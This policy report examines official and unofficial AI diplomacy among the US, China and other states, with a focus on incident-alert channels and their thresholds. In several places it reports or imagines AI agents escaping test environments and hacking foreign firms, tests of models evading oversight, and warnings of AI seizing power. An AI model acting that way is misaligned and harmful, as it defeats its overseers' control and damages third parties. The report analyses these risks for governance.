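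| Accidents | Published research on deceptive models | Failures in unreleased models |
| Technical safety | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Better training on human ratings |
| Testing | Whether a model can evade oversight | Whether a model can help build weapons |

The advice on testing follows from how evaluators work. To find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, they try to bring out its full ability, perhaps by training it further on the subject. Instructions for a good test therefore partly explain how to make the model more dangerous. A model's ability to evade its own operators would be harder for a rival to turn into a weapon.

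Guest and Williams acknowledge that tests of whether a model can copy itself are an exception, because they may teach people to build more capable agents. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, so the exception covers more than it did in 2024.

This is a problem for anyone who follows Kimmel's ranking, because its leading subjects include biological and chemical weapons, where discussing tests in detail is most likely to help people who want to cause harm. Participants could still compare rules for screening DNA orders, or discuss how a company should respond when a user asks for help with a pathogen. Given this risk, it makes sense that Siddiqui and colleagues leave dangerous-capability tests to governments, which can decide which secrets to share.

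*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about joint research. It adds the danger of sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in software that both countries use. It judges research on verification (checking claims about AI systems) and writing down common procedures to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or testing. An inspector who checks how much computing power a company used for training need not learn how the model works, although a visit to the data centre might reveal other secrets. Common procedures mostly record what both sides already know.

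Siddiqui and two co-authors, Conor McGurk and Yoshua Bengio, are involved in the International Dialogues. Readers can check their reasoning, but people who organise dialogues would naturally like to find that some subjects are safe to discuss.

Neither analysis weighs the risks of leaks against the benefits of talking. Guest and Williams deliberately leave out that question and the risk that spies will target participants. They also describe plausible ways for information to leak but don't show that it often does. A retired general or a law professor probably knows little about an unreleased model, so the warning applies mainly to company staff. Organisers could reduce the risk by setting the agenda beforehand from published documents, so that the choice of subjects reveals little.

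### Testing one subject: notification of AI incidents

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into a logistics firm in Shenzhen. Kimmel reports that agents had escaped and hacked other companies by September 2026. Should the American government tell the Chinese government, and could experts usefully discuss this in Track II?

The documents overlap considerably on incident reporting. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, notes that laws in California and New York, like Chinese frameworks, require companies to report serious incidents. New York's law gives them about 72 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also finds similarities with the European Union's code of practice, which gives companies two days to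 report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

But these rules require a company to inform its own authorities. A government that wants to hear about accidents at home may still not want a rival to hear about them. There is also less overlap in how an incident is defined. For example, the American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control" in the two glossaries differ.

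Incident notification has passed part of the feasibility test, since the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for it. Neither had explained what counts as an AI incident, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Agreeing to a channel is also easier than using it, as the failed American call during the balloon crisis showed. The former officials in Kimmel's poll put only two subjects above 50%, and incident notification was not one of them, so they would probably not be surprised if the channel went unused.

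It is most valuable when an accident looks like an attack. Chinese investigators who traced the break-in to American servers might blame the American government. A call within hours could prevent this, especially if the caller could help shut the agent down. The governments would first have to agree which events deserve such a call, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that they set up a way to define urgent safety concerns. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, such as a list of the systems the agent had entered.

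Sharing that evidence risks leaking sensitive information. Even from a short notice, Beijing would learn that an American company had an agent capable of escaping and breaking into a foreign firm. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump, speaking about American AI in general after the September summit, said he was "not looking to open it up". Bucknall and colleagues note that any common procedure would have to specify how serious an incident must be to be reported and who should receive which information.

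Older agreements offer a way to limit what a government has to reveal. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents and the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. Under the health rules, a government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its impact is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

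A similar rule for AI could depend on an incident's effects rather than the model that caused them. The break-in in Shenzhen would qualify because it was unexpected and had already crossed a border. The notice could state when the break-in began, which systems it affected, whether it was continuing and whom to call, while leaving out the model's weights, its training methods and the details of the test. Since the Chinese firm might discover the break-in anyway, the notice would reveal less than it first seems to.

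This rule would miss an agent that escaped its test environment but got no further than the company's own network. Such near misses may teach other developers the most, but reporting them would also reveal the most to a rival, who would otherwise know nothing about them. Governments could perhaps exchange general lessons months later, once the model was no longer secret.

Track II participants could help with the rule itself. Both teams could apply the four questions to the same invented accidents, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did with military crises, and see where their answers differed. Nobody would have to describe a real accident, and officials would learn which cases their own definition needs to settle.

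## Official talks on AI between China and Western governments, 2024 to 2026

An idea that passes from an unofficial dialogue to governments should eventually appear in official talks, but China and Western governments have held few official talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in May 2024 and did not meet again until September 2026. British and Chinese officials met in May 2025. The governments published little about any of these meetings, so outsiders often find official talks about as hard to check as unofficial ones.

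### Geneva, May 2024

An official from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation to the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge. Neither country's arms control officials ran the talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

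The Americans had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted chip controls lifted, so neither delegation could give the other much of what it wanted. The American experts did not issue export licences, and the Chinese diplomats, who handled North American affairs, probably could not explain how a Chinese laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities.

Ryan Hass told the Brookings podcast that the meeting was "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about its agenda and outcome. Hass was not in government at the time, but what is known about the delegations supports this judgement. He recommends that diplomats agree on the agenda before meeting. That would have exposed the disagreement about chips sooner, though it would not have settled it.

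Asia Society argues instead that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of president mainly because it was run by generalist diplomats and White House staff, rather than by institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. This probably gives too much weight to staffing. The new administration openly mocked AI safety in 2025 and would have had little interest in continuing Biden's talks, whoever had led them. A permanent office would still have kept the records and contacts from the talks.

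The two governments did not hold another official meeting on AI for 28 months, although Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima six months after Geneva.

### Britain and China, May 2025

During this gap, British and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal dialogue on AI, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Chris Jones, the Foreign Office's director for international science and technology, led the British side. AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter, lists the other agencies that took part, including China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, as well as the British technology department and Cabinet Office.

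The talks with Britain appeared closer to what Asia Society recommends than the Geneva talks were, since several of the Chinese agencies involved regulate AI companies. Yet the published results had little substance. The Chinese readout recorded support for the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, for a United Nations agreement on digital technology and for further exchanges. Britain had not published a readout when the newsletter appeared. The British government has often been interested in the safety of frontier AI, so its officials may have raised the subject, but nothing public confirms this.

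A few days earlier, the Chinese ambassador in London had called for risk testing and urgent international cooperation. He also warned that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far. China had made the same complaint in Geneva, where it divided the delegations, but there is no evidence that it dominated the talks with Britain.

### The May agreement and the September proposal

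Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US government did not issue a matching statement, as Asia Society points out, though American officials talked freely about the agreement.

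President Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the AI discussions with China differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. When reporters asked Trump what kind of guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who is not an official, expected a broader agenda than in 2024. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he suggested that the governments could compare ways of managing AI's effects on society, such as its effect on jobs for young people.

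Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started after about eighteen, on 20 September, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up, but the Chinese readout did not mention the proposal.

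The Americans left out the subject that had divided the delegations in Geneva, which was also the one China most wanted to discuss. This made an agreement easier to reach but probably less valuable to Beijing.

Both governments had also moved AI from diplomats to trade negotiators. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Bessent and He answer to leaders who care a great deal about trade, so the change gave AI issues a way to reach those leaders. It also tied the AI talks to the schedule of trade negotiations. If the tariff truce collapses, the officials responsible for the AI talks will also be handling the tariff dispute.

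### The White House summit

Trump and Xi adopted the idea of an alert channel four days later, at the White House. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but refers to "AI" throughout.

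The White House said that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this. Its Foreign Ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording" and that the parties could keep discussing the question, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The talks thus produced two names for the technology, although the trade press had expected a common terminology. The difference does little harm as long as both governments mean all AI. But if an American drafter wrote "SI incidents", a Chinese reader could think the phrase covered only incidents with extremely capable systems.

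Xi said at the White House that the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He wanted them to draw on each other's strengths "rather than guarding against each other", which is hard to reconcile with American chip controls. Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

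### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent previewed the next summit in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". But he warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

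Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ more than they did in September. According to the Chinese readout, relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

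Washington had not yet published its own account of the summit when Bloomberg covered it in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the American version comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists on 20 November. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He still cared about that lead in November, when he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

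Bessent went further in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

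These versions of the rule would have very different effects on a radar-hunting drone that can attack without its operator's approval. If humans must be involved in any military decision, somebody may have to approve the strike, which Pentagon policy doesn't require. If the rule covers only major actions, a strike on one radar may be too small to count. If it covers only the launch of an operation, an officer could order a campaign and leave thousands of drones to choose their targets. Governments already follow this last version, since none is known to let software start a war.

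The published Chinese text contains none of the three. It doesn't mention military decisions, and "human control" of AI in general could apply to a chatbot or a power grid as easily as to a weapon. Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier, and nobody described it then as a military agreement.

Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more specific, or the presidents may have discussed weapons and Beijing chose not to publish it. Beijing added a missing line on military AI within hours of the Lima meeting, but it seems to have made no similar addition after Shenzhen. Until it does, the understanding is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement, for which both governments published the same words about nuclear weapons.

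As of early December, neither government appears to have published an agreed text or an account of a separate working session on AI in November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they could put the military understanding in writing.

### What the alert channel needs

To be useful in an emergency, the alert channel needs a threshold for when officials should call, a staffed contact point in each country, and a duty to answer. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted after the September summit that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

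The closest thing to a public threshold is Bessent's original proposal, which covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The two governments' published outcomes refer only to "incidents". The proposal would also be hard to apply. In the imagined case of the American agent that breaks into a Shenzhen logistics firm, officials in Washington might see an embarrassing accident at a private company while officials in Beijing already see a national security event. The caller would have to guess how the other side sees the incident before deciding whether to call.

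Secrecy makes it even harder to agree on an alert threshold. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies are to develop classified tests to determine which models have advanced cyberattack capabilities. If Washington based its threshold on those tests, it couldn't tell Beijing exactly where the threshold was. A threshold based on an incident's effects would avoid this problem.

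Neither government has publicly named a contact point, and it isn't obvious whom they would choose. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who understand frontier models often lack the authority to make decisions about them, and those with the authority often can't evaluate the models. In the United States, the Treasury negotiated the channel but has a small staff and little experience with AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows most about testing but can't order a company to do anything. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new director after four days over his previous job at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has both knowledge and influence, but as an intelligence agency it would be an awkward partner for Beijing.

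China has at least as many candidates, including its internet regulator, the ministries or commissions for industry, planning, science and foreign affairs, two security ministries and the armed forces. If an American official reported the escaped agent to the Commerce Ministry, whose negotiators handled the September talks, someone there would have to find the police or security officials who could warn Chinese companies before the agent reached a second one. A single office in each country that works around the clock and already has the relevant officials' phone numbers would save hours.

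A working phone line doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. Kimmel recounts that when Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, called during the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect him. It was clear that the event was serious enough and which line to use, but the Chinese side was unwilling to talk. Neither government has published any commitment that would prevent the same thing from happening on the AI channel.

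A crisis channel between Washington and Beijing is most likely to fail when the country harmed by an AI incident makes the call. If an American hospital is under attack and the trail leads to a Chinese laboratory, an American official would be calling for an explanation, as Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin presumably was when Beijing declined his call after the 2023 balloon incident. Chinese officials who answered might have to admit an accident, deny an attack or say they knew nothing, and could find it safer not to answer. But if Washington calls to warn that an American AI agent is loose in Chinese networks, Beijing has a strong reason to listen, because the warning might help it limit the damage.

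The governments could reduce this problem by each promising to acknowledge a message within an hour and name a technical contact, without having to accept responsibility or put a minister on the line. Regular test calls would then reveal a broken line or an unwilling contact before a crisis. The military memorandum might contain a similar promise, but its text is not public either. Even if it does, the governments would still have to decide which line to use if the runaway system were a military drone.

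### Delay and standing

Some American critics think that China gains from talks like these even if they achieve nothing. As Kimmel summarises their case, Beijing has an incentive to concede very little, and long negotiations prolong a status quo it often prefers. Talks also let it present itself as a responsible power. The critics point out that China was slow to carry out earlier promises on cyber theft and trade, and that its companies copy American models.

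There is some evidence that Beijing hopes to use its relationship with Trump to slow American restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg during the Shenzhen summit that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". Xi's friendship with Trump might help, because Trump's officials disagree about how strict the controls should be.

China also gains standing from the talks, but the Trump administration has already granted much of it. Bessent calls the United States and China the world's "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", and the Lima statement under Biden had already put the two presidents on an equal footing. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's Foreign Ministry described the new dialogue as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, while insisting on a central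 role for the United Nations. Beijing can therefore appear both as Washington's equal and as a defender of countries outside the talks.

Kimmel replies that these are fair points but do not show that careful cooperation on safety is hopeless. Officials can leave export controls to the economic talks. The two countries will never agree on censorship, so Washington should develop countermeasures and promote American AI abroad. Other dangers threaten both countries, such as terrorists using a model to build a weapon, and the two sides can discuss these without either giving up an advantage.

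The events of November support this reply on one important point. Talks can delay American policy only if Washington holds back to protect them, but it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. Beijing objected but went ahead with the meeting. The argument that talks cause delay would be stronger if American officials had postponed the rules for the sake of the dialogue, or if they began to postpone domestic safety legislation because a deal with China might be near. The delays so far are also hard to blame on one side, because neither government has explained why the talks that Bessent expected by July took place in September.

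Chinese commentators are suspicious of Washington in turn. Before the September summit, some claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, Asia Times (2026) reports. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, gave a more plausible explanation in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He thinks the United States wants both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has said almost the same thing. A Chinese official might reasonably ask why the country that is behind should agree. The best answer is that an escaped agent or an engineered virus would harm China whichever country was ahead.

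### Ideas that experts had raised earlier

Several parts of the 2026 agreements had often come up in unofficial discussions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents" on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing. Two days later Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, summarises both essays. Bessent made his proposal four months later.

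This is a close match, but governments have built hotlines since the Cold War, and American officials could have proposed another without Xiao's suggestion. Xiao's essay is better evidence that it was acceptable to discuss a channel publicly in China before Washington proposed one. It doesn't show whether Xiao helped make the idea acceptable or already knew it was.

Sun Chenghao also suggested in May that the governments discuss chips separately to improve the atmosphere, and in July two American researchers recommended leaving export controls out of the talks. Greer left them out in September. The simplest explanation here is American self-interest, because the US government did not want to negotiate about its controls in any setting.

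Bessent's promise to exchange testing methods resembles the Digital Economy dialogue's recommendation on compatible testing. He made the promise to the National Committee, which runs that dialogue and could have given him the idea. But treasury secretaries often speak to such groups, and his staff could have taken the idea from American testers.

In May, Sun proposed extending the Lima principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Russia, but governments have so far not done so. Trump and Xi had an opportunity in Shenzhen, where they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (full text in Xinhua, 2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it mentions neither AI nor human control. Chinese commentators objected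 that three-way nuclear negotiations would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. Sun's proposal would not limit arsenal sizes, so the three governments could still discuss it in the promised dialogue.

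## Informal talks among friendly states and within regions

Most governments have no part in the American-Chinese talks on AI, but many of their officials discuss the subject informally with each other. Talks between friendly governments have a different purpose, because neither side needs to find out whether the other is preparing for war. A Japanese regulator, for example, may need to know whether a product that passes Canadian tests would also pass Japanese ones.

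### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) in 2019. According to CEPS (2021), it began as a dialogue among Canada, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Australia, Japan and Singapore now take part too. The forum is a Track 1.5 dialogue, in which senior officials from all seven participants meet experts from companies, universities and civil society under the Chatham House Rule.

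The forum held nine meetings in its first 18 months, according to Brookings, and met four times a year from 2023 to 2025. Brookings' published list of sessions shows that the forum often chooses topics tied to official events. In November 2024, participants discussed AI safety institutes just before the first meeting of the institutes' international network, in San Francisco. In May 2025 they gave their first reactions to a G7 framework under which developers report how they manage AI risks.

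The forum's three leaders know the officials who write AI rules. Cameron Kerry was once acting US commerce secretary, Elham Tabassi led the American standards agency's work on managing AI risks, and Andrea Renda of CEPS sat on the EU's own expert group on AI. These connections help the forum's ideas reach government easily, but they also make it hard to distinguish the forum's influence from that of its leaders.

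### Rules that fit together

The forum's first report, Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, published in October 2021, offers 15 recommendations and argues that compatible rules would spare companies duplicate work, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. For example, if the EU, Japan and the United States each classified a Canadian firm's software for reading chest X-rays differently and asked for different tests, the firm would have to prepare three sets of documents and perhaps build three versions of its model.

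On regulation, the report recommended that governments agree on a definition of AI, a way to sort systems by risk and a short list of uses to forbid. It also proposed a shared platform for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. If governments designed their sandboxes alike, the X-ray firm might need to go through only one. On standards, the report recommended that industry keep the lead and that governments pay for more academics to attend the meetings. It also proposed extending trade rules on standards, which cover only goods, to services. It modelled its proposals for joint research on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory.

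Participants in talks among friendly states have less need for deniability, since an Australian official, for example, can propose a common test without looking weak. They probably need confidentiality more to speak frankly about domestic problems, as when a regulator wants to admit that a draft law is unworkable.

The participants were still concerned about their rival China, however. The 2021 report described it as a techno-authoritarian regime whose use of AI threatened human rights. It recommended encouraging Chinese engineers to help set international standards, and agreeing on penalties for anyone who used the standards bodies to stall. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a group of countries settling their position before talks with China.

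### A recommendation that governments carried out

The report's third recommendation was a common definition of AI that doesn't depend on particular techniques, and its influence on law is among the easiest to trace. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had defined AI as software built with any of the methods on an attached list, such as machine learning or statistical approaches. The forum warned that there was little time to agree on a better definition, because the draft was already going through the EU's legislature.

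In November 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its own definition of an AI system to a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The final AI Act of 2024 drops the list of techniques and uses nearly the same words as the OECD. So does the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Five of the forum's seven governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU) have signed that convention, which contains the kind of definition the forum wanted.

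The forum deserves only modest credit for this. In its report, it based the recommendation on the OECD experts' existing work and said that governments were already partly converging. The OECD had published an earlier version of its definition in 2019, the year the forum began. The forum may have helped by telling European officials that friendly governments disliked the list, but the officials had many other ways to learn that. The forum's suggested ban on social scoring by governments was even less original, since the Commission had included one in its draft six months earlier.

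In 2022 the forum narrowed its proposal for joint research to privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of AI for climate monitoring (Brookings 2022). With privacy-enhancing technologies, hospitals in several countries could train one model without sharing patient records. Britain and the United States had already announced a joint prize competition for these technologies in December 2021. In January 2023 the United States and the EU agreed to do joint AI research in five areas, including climate forecasting. Governments were moving in the direction the forum proposed, but partly ahead of it. If all seven governments set up a shared sandbox platform, that would be much better evidence of the forum's influence, because the idea is less common.

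At the report's launch, Nadine Dorries, then Britain's digital secretary, called it "excellent". Ministers often praise reports at launches, and doing so doesn't commit them to anything.

### The session of July 2026

The forum met on 23 July 2026 to review that summer's AI summits. Brookings published the participants' briefing, the questions they were asked and an anonymised summary of what they said. The public can therefore see more of this meeting than of most official ones, but not which government held which view.

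Participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators of AI beyond the government safety institutes, and more data on how systems behave in real use. Several wanted models tested continuously rather than once before release, because models change afterward. They also worried that incident reports would be impossible to compare if every jurisdiction counted incidents differently. New York and California have coordinated their definitions, a small-scale example of the kind of solution the forum favors.

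The participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents with models that anyone can download. The two countries agreed to an incident channel that month, but only with each other. The forum's members will have to accept whatever definition of an incident the two choose.

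Some of the discussion was about whether friendly states could rely on access to American models. The American government had delayed the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted to be sure that they would keep their access. Speakers also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or too expensive. Allies that build services such as hospital software on American models have to predict American policy almost as carefully as rivals do.

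Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its general donors. All four would save money if governments made their rules compatible. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but a forum funded by consumer groups might have spent more time on which country's rules were best and less on how to align them.

### Southeast Asia's defence institutes

The most detailed public record of a regional meeting is the *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025), which summarises each country's presentation by name. The network, known as NADI, links military research institutes in Southeast Asia and met in Pattaya, Thailand, in August 2025 to discuss AI in defence. The meeting was Track II mainly in its title, since many of the speakers were military officers and a Thai major general chaired it.

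Nine of the ten countries then in ASEAN attended. Cambodia did not. The report gives no reason, but Thai and Cambodian troops had fought along their border a month earlier, and the Thai armed forces were the hosts. If the fighting was the reason, the region's informal channel failed to bring together the two members that most needed to talk.

The presenters differed on how ambitious regional cooperation should be. An Indonesian general wanted a permanent working group on military AI, and another Indonesian officer proposed a binding code of conduct. Adam Leong Kok Wey, of Malaysia's National Defence University, preferred to add AI to the existing ASEAN Cyber Defence Network to avoid duplication. He also warned that AI might one day escape human control and seize power, a fear familiar to the American and Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues. Vietnam's delegate recommended starting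 with less sensitive fields.

The participants reached agreement mostly by keeping everyone's ideas. The report recommends both Indonesia's "Code of Responsible Military AI" and Brunei's "Defence AI Code of Practice", without explaining how they would differ. In a single paragraph, it suggests both creating a new centre for sharing intelligence about AI threats and using existing bodies, so a defence minister would still have to choose among the proposals.

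The route to those ministers is unusually clear, because the chairman sends them the report through their senior officials. But the ministers had already adopted a joint statement on AI in defence in February 2025, in which they welcomed ASEAN's guide on AI ethics ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Several speakers in Pattaya built on that statement, and Brunei's speaker pointed out gaps in it. If the ministers later adopt a code, the meeting may deserve credit for the details but not for putting AI on the agenda.

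### The wider Asia-Pacific

The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), founded in 1993, advises official forums including the East Asia Summit. It calls itself a Track II, or unofficial, body, although officials can attend in a private capacity. Its outlook, CSCAP (2026), includes an essay by the Japanese researcher Umi Ariga on military technology in Northeast Asia. A warning of a missile launch in Korea would pass through satellites, automated processing and data links before any person saw it. Each step saves time but gives an attacker another place to corrupt the message, and officers with minutes to decide may not be able to tell an attack from a fault. Ariga wants governments to address AI, cyber and space risks together. The essay is one expert's view, which CSCAP says does not represent its member committees.

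A CSCAP study group on nuclear weapons met in Seoul in September 2025, with 23 experts from 11 committees. The co-chairs' account, Pacific Forum's *2026 CSCAP Study Group on Nonproliferation and Disarmament in the Asia Pacific* (2025), has only two sentences on AI. They describe Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation of keeping "a human in the loop" as a success, but overstate its scope, since the leaders' statement was about nuclear launch decisions. No Chinese experts attended, so the others reconstructed China's arguments from conversations elsewhere, with nobody present who could correct them.

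The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), which advises the region's economic forum, APEC, has brought the United States and China together more successfully. PECC's *Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Accelerator and Preparing for AI Transformation* (2025) records that its American and Chinese committees helped organise a conference on AI governance in Singapore. In August 2026, PECC ran an exercise in Dalian, China, to test whether participants would know whom to call if an AI failure disrupted shipping across several borders.

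After each of three rounds, every participant separately recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. According to PECC (2026), concern and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, and the organisers concluded that governments would have to respond before they had fully diagnosed the problem. This is a better record than most dialogues keep, because it shows what individuals thought before the group agreed on an explanation. PECC briefed APEC's senior officials on the event the same month. There is no public information on whether any of them then changed a contact list.

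Pairs of friendly states also hold informal talks. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says it ran a first Track 1.5 dialogue on AI in Seoul with a South Korean policy institute, co-hosted by the Canadian embassy. The two governments had already signed a broad partnership, so the experts were adding detail to an official framework.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and have no formal talks. In June 2026, former generals, diplomats and politicians from both countries met in Colombo, alongside a conference run by a London think tank. Hindustan Times' *India, Pak conduct Track 2 diplomacy*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that they discussed terrorism, shared rivers, communication in a crisis and how to prevent escalation, but does not list AI among the topics.

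India and Pakistan disagreed even about what kind of meeting the Colombo dialogue was. *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue* (Yousaf, 2026), a Pakistani newspaper report, called it Track 1.5. Indian government sources told NDTV that it was not, because only Pakistan had sent a serving official. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said "we really take no cognisance" of such events, though a government might say this even if it found them useful.

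Participants may not speak freely either. In ETV Bharat's *India, Pakistan Keep Holding Track II Meetings Yet Formal Ties Remain Icy* (2026), Radha Kumar, an Indian academic who used to take part in such talks, says that many participants end up as mouthpieces for their governments.

Earlier meetings dealt more closely with technology and nuclear risk. *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024) draws on three dialogues that the London think tank BASIC held with British government funding. Only one brought Indians and Pakistanis together. The participants were confident that each country would show restraint in a crisis, and the writers fear this confidence could turn into complacency. They propose a permanent Track II forum to study how the two sides misread each other's signals. The forum could also recommend extending existing agreements to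 cover cyberattacks and attacks on nuclear command systems.

The most detailed documents on AI and nuclear weapons in South Asia come from workshops where Americans met separately with Indians and Pakistanis. The workshops discussed the "fail-safe review", in which a government asks experts who don't run its nuclear forces to look for ways a weapon could be used by mistake or without permission. The experts might ask, for example, whether an officer could check an AI system's missile alert against a second source before it reached the prime minister. The findings stay secret, and no other country has to verify anything.

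At the New Delhi workshop in February 2025, participants singled out AI, cyberattacks and quantum computing as threats to nuclear command, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Indian participants argued that India's risks were lower than America's. Because India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, it can store warheads apart from missiles, which leaves more time to discover a false alarm. Pakistani participants at their first workshop thought that fail-safe measures would be credible only if states adopted them together (NTI, 2025).

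The summaries show that the Indian participants saw value in a review that requires no agreement with Pakistan, while the Pakistanis doubted that such a review would reassure anyone. This gap may have narrowed by May 2026, when the Pakistani workshop had become a Track 1.5 meeting and its participants agreed that reviews by individual states were an important way to reduce risk, though no substitute for arms control. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) reports that they also suggested the United States might update the AI part of its own review, which it finished in 2024.

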